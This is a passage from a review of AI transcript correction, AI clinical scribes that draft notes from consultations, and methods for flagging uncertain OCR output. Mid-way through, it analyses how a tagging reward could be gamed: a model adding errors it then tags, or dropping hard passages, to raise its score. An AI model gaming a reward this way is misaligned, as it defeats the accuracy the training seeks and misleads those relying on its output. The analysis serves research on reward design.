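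Without the audio, the model changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". It also changed "oxyconosol", a garbled form of the antifungal drug oxiconazole, to "oxycontin", an opioid. The formula doesn't count the second change as damage, because the word was wrong before and after. But a pharmacist would probably question "oxyconosol" and might not question "oxycontin". In another transcript, the model correctly changed "forxa" to the diabetes drug "forxiga", but a text-only corrector can't tell that this correction is right and the "oxycontin" one is wrong.

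Some of the spoiled transcripts contain only harmless spelling changes, and few of the medical transcripts were free of errors to begin with. The instructions also differed between the versions with and without audio, so the audio may not explain the whole difference. But the text-only instructions were stricter, and when the model was correcting its own drafts, they told it to leave a passage unchanged if it was unsure.

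A more readable transcript can also have the wrong meaning. In *AI_LectureNote*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied medical lectures given in a mixture of Korean and English. A text-only rewriting step raised the share of English terms written in English letters from 39% to 71%, which makes the notes easier to search. But after rewriting, 34 of the 282 sentences differed in meaning from the reference. Among the 101 sentences with a cue to direction, such as "hyper-" or "hypo-", the number with a wrong or missing cue rose from 7 to 11. The speech recogniser may have caused some of the 34 differences, since the researchers didn't check its raw output for other changes in meaning. One researcher did all the labelling, and the test covered only four lectures.

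### When to correct and when to leave the text alone

Correcting only doubtful text can limit the damage. Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*, left transcripts that were probably accurate uncorrected, and found that this could help weaker recognisers. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, trained a model to use the recogniser's confidence in each word. It made 10% fewer word errors than ordinary correction on one collection of disordered speech and 47% fewer on another.

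Extra checks can keep a model from badly damaging a transcript without making it much more accurate. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025), simple correction of Mandarin transcripts raised the character error rate from 5.06% to 53.10%, mainly because the model added text. Having the model look for errors first lowered the rate to 8.19%, still worse than no correction. The full method, which also corrected in several steps and verified the answer, reached 4.69%. This was 0.37 percentage points better than the original transcripts and took more than three times as many tokens as simple correction.

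The evidence favours correction for searching a large collection with many errors, if a strong model handles the language well or has been trained on similar texts. It favours leaving the text unchanged when it is already nearly clean, when only a small general model is available, or when the model handles the language poorly. A library that corrects its text should still test the model on a sample at each level of quality, because an average can hide errors the model adds to the cleanest pages. Names, doses and measurements need checking against the page or the recording, whatever the overall error rate. For the clinic note, the pipeline could store the corrected words for searching and keep the original line beside them, with the █ still in the blood pressure.

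## Clinical notes written by AI scribes from imperfect transcripts

An AI scribe is a program that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Unlike a text corrector, which is supposed to keep the speaker's words, a scribe shortens the conversation and replaces most of the wording, so a doctor who reads the note later can't easily tell which statements came from clear speech.

### From a conversation to a note

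A typical scribe uses a speech recogniser to turn the audio into a transcript and a language model to rewrite the transcript as a note. Many notes have four headings: what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan. The clinician is supposed to check the draft before it enters the patient's record.

For example, a door might slam during a consultation, so that the transcript reads "I can't take [inaudible], it brings me out in a rash." A careful note would read "Allergy: drug name inaudible, check with patient." But allergy entries normally name a drug, so the language model might fill in a plausible one, such as penicillin. This is even more likely if the speech recogniser left out the [inaudible] mark.

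A doctor's change of mind can cause an error in the note even when every word is clear. If a doctor says "I'll give you amoxicillin, actually no, doxycycline", the transcript should contain both drugs, but the note should list only doxycycline as prescribed. A model that misses the retraction will list the wrong drug. A small change of wording can also turn a tentative plan, such as "we may need a heart tracing", into a record of a test that was ordered or performed.

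### Errors in 565 notes from three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, called A, B and C. The set consisted of 57 recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 American outpatient visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes in different formats for each consultation. No scribe had access to a patient record.

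Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately checked each of these against the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject it if there was a reasonable case for doing so. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings, which the researchers estimate describe about 265 distinct errors. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one upheld finding.

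The table shows some of the main groups.

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient with an inaudible name became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
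| Vague time turned into a date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 10 | A note of a telephone call included physical findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that still needed booking became one performed that day |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A thumb splint, described below |

In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B's note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a treatment for suspected heart attacks, so a doctor who believed the note might wrongly withhold it. The invented names also filled gaps without any sign that the information was missing. The study shows that scribes fill such gaps but not how often, because Fox and colleagues didn't count how many times a scribe marked a detail as unknown instead of inventing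 one.

Every word was audible in the splint case. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A's note read "Thumb spica applied". Scribe B also recorded the splint. All 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they don't show how often scribes mishandle retractions.

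### How strict the checking was

Two clinicians reviewed samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had upheld. One, a co-author, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld findings, and the other, who was independent, agreed with all 12 in a different sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept whatever a checker has flagged.

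The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 recheck the proposed errors in 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It upheld 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in 54.8% of the same notes.

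"One note in three" is therefore the result under one strict standard, and most of the notes contained something that a less strict reviewer would correct. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, lowers the main figure to 24.8%. The study also had no clinician-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

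### Poor audio or poor summarising

Scribe A offers the clearest evidence about summarising because it worked from text and couldn't mishear anything, though the transcripts contained some inaudible passages. Of its 282 notes, 60 (21.3%) had at least one upheld error. All the missing diagnoses in the table and seven of the 11 splint findings came from Scribe A.

The rates for Scribes B and C were about 40% and 42%, but the extra errors can't be attributed to audio alone, since these are different products. The study can't fully separate mishearing from bad summarising for those two scribes, because it compared their notes with existing transcripts of the consultations, not with their own recognisers' output. When Scribe C changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine, either step could have caused the error. The physical examinations in notes of telephone calls almost certainly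 came from the summarising step, because no misheard word would produce a whole examination.

A scribe company's study of summarising, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences from notes that language models wrote. Fox and colleagues report that it found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences. If such errors were spread at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

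Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, tried to separate the causes of missing facts in notes from 3,000 real American primary-care visits. They had a language model draft the notes from automatic transcripts and compared the drafts with reference notes based on the patients' health records. Another model then assigned a cause to each missing fact.

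| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart | 32.9% |
| The clinician saw or measured it but didn't say it aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript, but the drafting model omitted it | 14.9% |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% |
| The speakers used everyday words where the record was specific | 2.6% |
| The speech recogniser garbled it | 0.8% |
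| Other | 5.6% |

By this count, the drafting model lost about 19 times as many facts as the recogniser. The true ratio is probably lower, because the model that assigned the causes read the automatic transcript without the audio. If the recogniser had skipped a sentence, the missing fact could easily have been counted in one of the first two rows. The table also leaves out wrong and invented facts, which matter more for patient safety than many omissions.

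The same researchers damaged clean transcripts in controlled ways and measured how many facts from the reference note still appeared in the draft. For one set of consultations, the share was 87.3% with the original transcripts, 81.8% when similar-sounding terms replaced some of the medical ones (such as "Lorazepam" for "Losartan"), and 61.3% when some of the speakers' turns were missing. The score counts a wrong drug as one missing fact, the same as an omitted drug, even though lorazepam is a sedative and losartan treats high blood pressure.

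Cohen and colleagues also let the drafting model ask a simulated clinician up to five short questions. This added 4.6 points for the transcripts with missing turns but only 0.5 points for those with words replaced by similar-sounding ones. One likely reason is that an error such as "Lorazepam" is a real drug name, so nothing prompts the model to ask about it. On the real visits, about 8% of the questions led to a less complete note, because the model sometimes rewrote correct text after an answer that added no new information.

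Sometimes the speech recogniser and the writing step both contribute to an error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a Dutch-speaking heart clinic, describes a note in which the heart drug nebivolol became the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". The recogniser probably transcribed the end of the drug's name as the Dutch words for "no fun", and the writing step then presented them as something the patient had said.

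A better transcript also doesn't guarantee a better note. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the transcripts and notes of six scribes separately. Two scribes had good transcripts and excellent notes, while another had excellent transcripts but only good notes.

Some errors arise before either step. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a test with simulated consultations, an interpreter made 20 errors while translating between patient and clinician: nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions. Notes from one of the two AI scribes repeated 11 of these errors, and notes from the other repeated 12. Of the ten errors in translating the patient's words, one scribe's notes repeated eight and the other's repeated all ten, perhaps because the scribes had only the interpreter's version to work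 from.

### Wrong drugs and diagnoses in English records

Real patients have found similar errors in their own records. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 accounts of AI scribes for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). One patient, who works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. Several other patients noticed errors that a health professional had missed.

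Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes more of the watchdog's cases. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result of "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test hadn't found. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

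These accounts don't show whether the recogniser or the summariser was at fault. "Null", for example, could have disappeared at either step. They also don't give an error rate, because people chose whether to send them in. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

*Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the province's auditor general reviewed more systematic tests of scribes, based on two simulated consultations. Of the 20 approved scribes, nine invented information, 12 recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed details about mental health, according to *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026). These counts don't separate mishearing from bad summarising either.

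In Great Britain, the medicines regulator, the MHRA, does not classify a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). The same software becomes a device if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis. A scribe is also a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself.

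The Royal College of Physicians objects that this leaves responsibility with individual clinicians and hospital trusts. Fox and colleagues note that NHS England tells organisations to get a scribe's error rate from the supplier and to audit the scribe's notes, but sets no standard method for calculating the rate. Because Fox and colleagues' result changed so much with the instruction, two suppliers could report very different rates for equally accurate scribes.

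### Whether stated doubt survives rewriting

Doctors often express doubt on purpose. "Possible pneumonia" may call for a scan, while "pneumonia" may call for immediate treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether language models keep such distinctions when they rewrite hospital documents.

The researchers used word patterns to find 9,184 mentions of medical conditions in 1,200 documents. They sorted the mentions into five levels: absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and only under investigation. Three models summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Each model did both tasks once with ordinary instructions and once with an added instruction to preserve uncertain statements. The table shows the results for the summaries. Its last two columns are shares of the conditions that remained.

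| Model and instruction | Conditions still in the summary | Same level of certainty | Made definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preserve doubt | 62.5% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, preserve doubt | 67.8% | 62.5% | 24.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ordinary | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
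| gpt-oss-120b, preserve doubt | 59.2% | 56.2% | 29.3% |

The added instruction helped every model, but they still turned roughly a quarter of the remaining conditions into definite diagnoses. The plain-language versions did worse, keeping the original level of certainty for only 43% to 48% of the remaining conditions even with the instruction. Patients are also less able than clinicians to question a diagnosis that sounds certain.

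When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the level of certainty in short excerpts, it was right 78.4% of the time. It can therefore recognise many of the distinctions that it fails to keep in a summary.

The exact rates should be read with some caution because about 35% of the mentions are plain denials such as "no pneumonia", which the published averages combine with real expressions of doubt. Two of the researchers also checked a sample and found that only 82% of the mentions had been extracted correctly. The documents were written records, so the test isolates the writing step but doesn't cover the looser ways people express doubt in conversation.

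*CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise unclear documentation. A clinician answered 46 questions about each of 50 hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the summary gave the patient's allergies, and chose "Unclear" for 38 of the 2,300 answers. For those 38, Gemini 3 Flash answered "Yes" 20 times and "No" 17 times, so it answered "Unclear" at most once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Yes" 15 times and "No" 20 times, so it answered "Unclear" at most three times.

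The models did use the "Unclear" label elsewhere, but rarely where the clinician did. For all 11 models in the study, at most 8% of their "Unclear" answers matched the clinician's. However, only one clinician labelled the summaries, and another might have labelled them differently. The models also judged finished summaries rather than writing them, so this is only indirect evidence about scribes. It suggests that a model may settle an ambiguous passage one way or the other, and that the choice depends on the model.

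### What a clinician's review catches

The main defence of AI scribes is that a clinician reviews every note. This helps because the clinician took part in the conversation and may remember what a garbled passage was about. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. But checking might not work as well for scribes, because an invented examination may not look odd on the page as a misheard word often does.

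There is little direct evidence on invented text. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers checked 50 AI drafts and found one that listed a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked on that draft removed these errors, but the least experienced one didn't. One draft and six physicians are too few to estimate how often physicians catch such errors in review.

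*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with real patients. Over two months, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and formally assessed 356 of them. According to SmarterArticles, 19 of the assessed notes (5.3%) had errors that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The physicians noticed these errors, but the assessment can't show how many others they missed.

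Clinicians don't always check AI-written documentation thoroughly. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI for documentation said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line, and those who trusted it more tended to check less. Most of the 56 used ChatGPT rather than an AI scribe, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

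None of these studies compared clinicians who could consult the audio or transcript with clinicians who couldn't, so the benefit of access is unknown, though it probably depends on the error. The transcript would be enough to correct the thumb splint error, because it contains the retraction. But if the recogniser wrote "Lorazepam" for "Losartan", the transcript would match the incorrect note, and the clinician would need the audio or a good memory to catch the mistake. Replaying the audio could show that the answer about allergies is inaudible, but Fraser's priming experiments suggest that a doctor who has just read "aspirin allergy" might think they hear it.

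Checking everything against the audio would also take much of the time a scribe saves. *For the record* cites one simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, far less than replaying a 15-minute consultation would take. Fox and colleagues suggest focusing checks on allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as done.

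Omissions are harder to catch because the note contains no sign of them, and a second language model with the full transcript also misses most of them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the study by Fox and colleagues, such checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered facts from clean ones, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for missing facts, where 0.5 is chance. Checkers did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

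## Marking doubtful words and measuring a model's doubt

Clinicians and archivists rarely have time to check every word of a long transcript against the recording or the page, but they could check a few words per page if the transcript marked the ones most likely to be wrong. A marked guess stays in the text, but the reader knows to doubt it. The more closely the marks match the actual errors, the more useful they are.

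### Training a model to tag its own errors

Guan, Lin and colleagues trained vision-language models to put tags around text they may have misread (*Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, 2026). They argue that developers usually reward a model only for accuracy, which encourages it to guess when it is unsure. A summary on the site Paper Notes gives details of the method.

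Under the rule used by Guan and colleagues, a model should tag only the words it misreads, including any that are clear on the page. A blurred word that it gets right from context should have no tag. KIE-HVQA, the test with the damaged word "Beautiful", instead penalises a model for filling in covered letters even when the result is right. The rule used by Guan and colleagues is easier to apply because a program can find the errors by comparing the output with the correct text, and nobody has to judge which letters are legible.

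The drawback is that it gives little protection in unusual cases. For the smudged dose on the clinic sheet, "50 mg" was correct 33 times out of 34. A model that estimates its own error rate accurately would write "50 mg" without a tag, even for the patient on 56 mg.

To score the tags, a program lines up the output with the correct text and counts the wrong words inside and outside the tags:

precision = wrong words inside tags / all words inside tags

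recall = wrong words inside tags / all wrong words

In an invented example, a model gets ten words wrong on a page. It tags eight words as doubtful, and six of those are wrong. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, its recall is 6/10, or 60%, and its F1 score is 0.67. An omitted word has no text to tag, so it counts as tagged if there is a tag next to the place where it belongs.

Training had two stages. In the first, the base model transcribed damaged pages, and a program found its errors and put tags around them. The researchers then trained the model to produce these tagged transcripts, errors included. If they had put the tags in the correct text instead, the model would have practised tagging words it couldn't have read from the image. Training on its own output can teach it which of its readings are unreliable. It could also learn to repeat its errors, so the researchers mixed in pages with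 correct transcripts.

The second stage uses GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier for damaged identity cards. The reward combines accuracy with a smaller credit for tagging errors:

reward = (1 − e) + 0.9 × e × F

Here e is the error rate and F is the tagging score, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. With perfect tags, F is 1 and the formula becomes:

reward = 1 − e + 0.9e = 1 − 0.1e

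On a page with an error rate of 20%, a model scores 0.80 with no tags and 0.98 with perfect tags. A page with no errors scores 1, so a model still scores highest by reading correctly.

If the weight were 1 instead of 0.9, perfect tags would bring the reward to 1 at any error rate. A model could then add errors and tag them without lowering its reward, which is easy because it can place the tags as it writes the errors. In a training run with a weight of 1, the tagging F1 rose to 0.811, but word accuracy fell to 0.767 from 0.839 at a weight of 0.9.

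With a weight below 1, an extra error lowers the reward of a model whose tags are already perfect, even if the model tags that error too. Paper Notes says this is always the case, but extra errors can raise the reward of a model that tags few of its errors. Suppose a model gets 10 words wrong on a page of 100, tags only two of them, and tags no correct words. By the formula, its reward is 0.950. If it gets two more words wrong and tags both, its reward rises to 0.957, because the better tagging score outweighs the lost accuracy. At about the precision and recall that the trained model eventually reached, adding two tagged errors would slightly lower the reward. The incentive to add errors therefore seems to apply mainly to a model that leaves most of its errors untagged, as one might early in training.

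The formula also does nothing to discourage needless tags on a page that the model reads perfectly, because when e is 0, the reward is 1 however many correct words the model tags. A test made up of damaged pages would hardly reveal this problem.

Another safeguard halves the tagging credit when the output is much longer or shorter than the correct text. Without it, a model could drop a difficult passage, put a tag beside the gap and get credit for all the missing words. When the researchers removed the safeguard, outputs became shorter and accuracy fell to 0.782.

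### Tagging results on Blur-OCR

Guan and colleagues built a benchmark called Blur-OCR from books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They degraded the page images with blur, noise, background textures, covered areas and lower resolution. The set has 107,520 training images and 2,048 test images. The F1 of 0.685 comes from the paper's abstract, and the other figures in the table come from Paper Notes.

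| System | Tagging F1 | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, threshold on word probabilities | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Five models compared | 0.491 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained to tag | 0.638 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

The trained 7B model tagged errors much better than the other systems and was about as accurate as the version with a probability threshold. Its recall was 0.62, so it missed about 38 of every 100 errors. The recall and F1 score together imply a precision of about 77%.

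At these rates, the model would get about 160 of every 1,000 words wrong and tag 100 of those, along with about 30 correct words. Someone who checked all 130 tagged words would still leave about 60 errors in the other 870, or one in every 14 or 15 words. The tags would help a volunteer decide where to look first, but the untagged text still couldn't be relied on for names or doses.

The commercial models scored lower than a system that tagged every word would have. GPT-4o got about 27% of the words wrong, so tagging every word would have given it a precision of 27%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.42. Its actual F1 of 0.039 suggests that it hardly used the tags, much as the models tested on the Uruguayan archive mostly did not mark unreadable text when instructed to. The three commercial models are also several generations old, and they lacked the trained models' practice with this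 tag format.

The first training stage was necessary, but perhaps mostly because it taught the format. Without it, the F1 was 0.009. With a character-level reward, the F1 was almost the same whether the first stage used randomly placed tags (0.298) or tags around the wrong words (0.300). The best result came from a first stage with tags tightly around the wrong characters, followed by a word-level reward.

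All the damage in Blur-OCR is artificial, and the training images have the same kinds of damage as the test images. Performance on real microfilm or creased prescriptions could be worse.

### Word probabilities

The 0.410 in the table comes from a method that needs no training in tagging. A program can flag places where the model's probability for the next token is spread over several candidates. The usual measure of this spread is entropy:

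H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy H is 0 when the model is certain. In the garbled blood pressure reading "1█0/80", the missing digit had a 45% chance of being 2, a 25% chance of being 3 and a 15% chance of being 1. If the remaining 15% all belongs to one other digit, the entropy is 1.84 bits. The smudged dose, with a 97% chance of being "50" and a 3% chance of being "56", has an entropy of 0.19 bits. A threshold of 1 bit would flag the blood pressure but not the dose.

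Entropy can locate a doubtful character only if the model gives substantial probability to more than one reading. A strong language prior can keep entropy low even where the ink has gone. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) slides a window along the output of a GPT-based OCR system to find stretches of high entropy, which should direct readers to doubtful passages as well as single tokens.

Some evidence suggests that token probabilities are a much better signal than a model's stated confidence. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible dishes to choose from. The models saw each photograph undamaged and with six kinds of damage at three strengths. For each answer, Ferdous recorded the model's stated confidence and the average probability of its answer tokens.

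The table shows how well each signal separated Qwen2-VL-2B's right answers from its wrong ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Photographs | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
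| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Very dark | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Ferdous concludes that the model has a strong internal signal of its own errors that its statements don't reflect. The data support this only loosely. The score for undamaged photographs depends on a single wrong answer, and most of the other conditions had fewer than ten wrong answers. Only the very dark photographs produced many errors, and for those both signals were weak and the model still stated an average confidence of 87%. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the model processes the picture, which would be sensible for scanned documents too.

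Token probabilities also seem less reliable on tasks that involve reading text. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Singaporean bank OCBC say that these probabilities correlate only weakly with whether extracted fields are correct. Choosing among four dishes is simpler than writing out an invoice number, which can contain one wrong digit among many near-certain ones. Averaging the token probabilities then hides the model's doubt about that digit, so a pipeline should keep the probability of each token.

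### Asking the model how sure it is

Any user can ask a model for its confidence, even through a service that doesn't reveal token probabilities. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, tested how well this works on damaged pictures. They put 78 questions about photographs to GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, and added noise, blur or compression to the pictures at five strengths. The questions were about subjects such as places, animals and the number of objects, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about transcription.

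As the damage grew, the models made more mistakes but stayed nearly as confident. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear and stated 95% confidence. After the researchers added more noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. For the counting questions, the researchers asked for a range that the model was 95% sure contained the true number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it.

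The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer and 60% of the answers are right, the ECE is 30 percentage points. If 90% are right, the ECE is 0, but the stated confidence still doesn't help find the errors, because wrong answers have the same confidence as right ones. Ferdous found almost exactly this on undamaged photographs, where stated confidence and token probability looked equally well calibrated although their AUROC scores were far apart. A pipeline that chooses which words to send to a person needs a signal that separates right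 words from wrong ones, and ECE doesn't measure how well a signal does that.

GPT-4 Vision had the lowest calibration error of the three models and refused to answer the difficult questions more often. Borszukovszki and colleagues take this as evidence that refusing can improve calibration. Part of the improvement comes from leaving refusals out of the calculation, which removed some of the hardest pictures. The three models are very old, but GPT-4.1 was similarly overconfident in the more recent cheque experiment.

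### Reading the model's internal states

A model's internal states may be a better guide to its errors than its statements are. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error in these states using probes, small networks that learn to predict from the states whether an answer is right.

The researchers had a model answer thousands of questions about text in images and scored each answer. For each layer, they averaged the model's internal representation over all the answer's tokens and trained a separate probe to predict from that average whether the answer was wrong. They kept the five probes that did best on held-out questions, and the system withheld an answer if most of the five predicted an error.

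The table compares this method with others on two open models. The score is the share of cases in which the system gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer "I don't know" if unsure | 0.427 | 0.504 |
| Asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Comparing five answers from the same model | 0.646 | 0.714 |
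| Average token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Training a second copy of the model as a judge | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Probes on internal states | 0.750 | 0.727 |

With the "I don't know" instruction, Qwen's scores in the paper match those of a model that answers every question. On one set, Qwen earned only 42% of the possible credit for its answers, yet it almost never answered "I don't know".

The probes moderately outperformed token probability on that same set of questions, scoring 0.789 against 0.665. A system that withheld all of Qwen's answers would score about 0.56, since most of them were wrong.

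The probes also did badly on unfamiliar material. When they were trained on one set of questions and tested on the others, comparing five answers worked better on average in seven of the eight combinations of model and training set. The exception was Qwen with probes trained on OCRBench v2, the most varied set. A hospital that used probes would therefore need labelled examples from its own forms, and perhaps new ones whenever the forms changed.

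Yao and colleagues report better results on images they damaged themselves, for example by putting white boxes over the text. Probes trained on ordinary images made the right decision in 82.5% of these cases on average. But if the text is covered, nearly every answer is likely to be wrong, so a probe that withheld every answer might score just as well. A mixture of readable and unreadable words would be a harder test.

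### Comparing several readings

Another approach is to run the recogniser more than once and see whether its readings agree. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a model five views of the same cropped word: the original image and four copies that were slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. These changes should not alter a correct reading, but they may alter an invented one.

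Their program first discards any reading too long to fit in the image. It then releases the most common reading if all of these conditions hold, and otherwise withholds the word:

- At least three readings remain, with no tie for the most common one.
- At least half of the remaining readings agree exactly.
- The others are not too different from it, with an average edit distance of at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

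The next table shows results on 3,000 words from photographs. The last column gives the results of a simpler rule that withheld about as many words but chose them by average token probability.

| Model | Words released | Error rate, all words | Error rate, released words | Error rate with the probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 89.5% | 110.5% | 8.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma3 | 94.9% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
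| GLM-OCR | 95.7% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |

These are character error rates. LLaVA-Phi3's was above 100% because it sometimes wrote long passages for a single word. About 101 of its readings had at least twice as many errors as the correct word had letters, and only about one of these remained after the check. The check's advantage over the probability rule was large for this model and small for GLM-OCR, the most accurate of the three. Some of this advantage may come from the check's length limit, which the probability rule lacked.

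The check was much worse at catching ordinary errors. Of the words it released from LLaVA-Phi3, 76.7% were exactly right, compared with 13.2% of those it withheld. That works out to about 900 wrong readings, of which the check withheld about 270, or 30%.

Five views of one smudge are also all missing the same ink. If a digit is gone, the model guesses from the same prior each time and may well write "50 mg" for all five. Gong and colleagues tested ordinary words from photographs, so their results don't show how the check performs on destroyed characters.

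Comparing different models should catch more invented text, as the Uruguayan microfilm suggested. *Consensus Entropy* measures how much several models' outputs differ for the same image and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. It needs no training. On Blur-OCR, comparing five models gave a tagging F1 of 0.491, well above the score of any single untrained model but well below that of the model trained to tag. Comparing models still misses wrong words that they all agree on.

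### Checking a value against the rest of the page

For business documents, a program can also check a value against evidence outside the model. Jin and colleagues extracted fields from invoices and advertising orders with Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A separate program then estimated the chance that each value was right from three kinds of evidence:

- Legibility: how sharp the image is around the value, and whether an ordinary OCR program reads the same text there.
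- Position: whether the value is where this field usually appears on similar documents.
- Consistency: whether the format is valid, the amounts add up and a second model returns the same value.

The two models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74, depending on the model and the documents. Agreement among five answers from the same model did no better, because the model often repeated the same wrong value. Using all the outside evidence gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99.

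The bank mainly needs to know how many fields it can accept without a human check. The researchers set a limit on the share of accepted values that may be wrong, then used documents with known answers to find a threshold that kept errors within that limit.

| Documents | Accepted by stated confidence (better model), 10% limit | Accepted with all checks, 10% limit | Accepted with all checks, 5% limit |
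|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 1.6% | 49.4% | 28.1% |
| Synthetic invoices | 7.0% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| Advertising orders | 2.9% | 70.8% | 41.3% |

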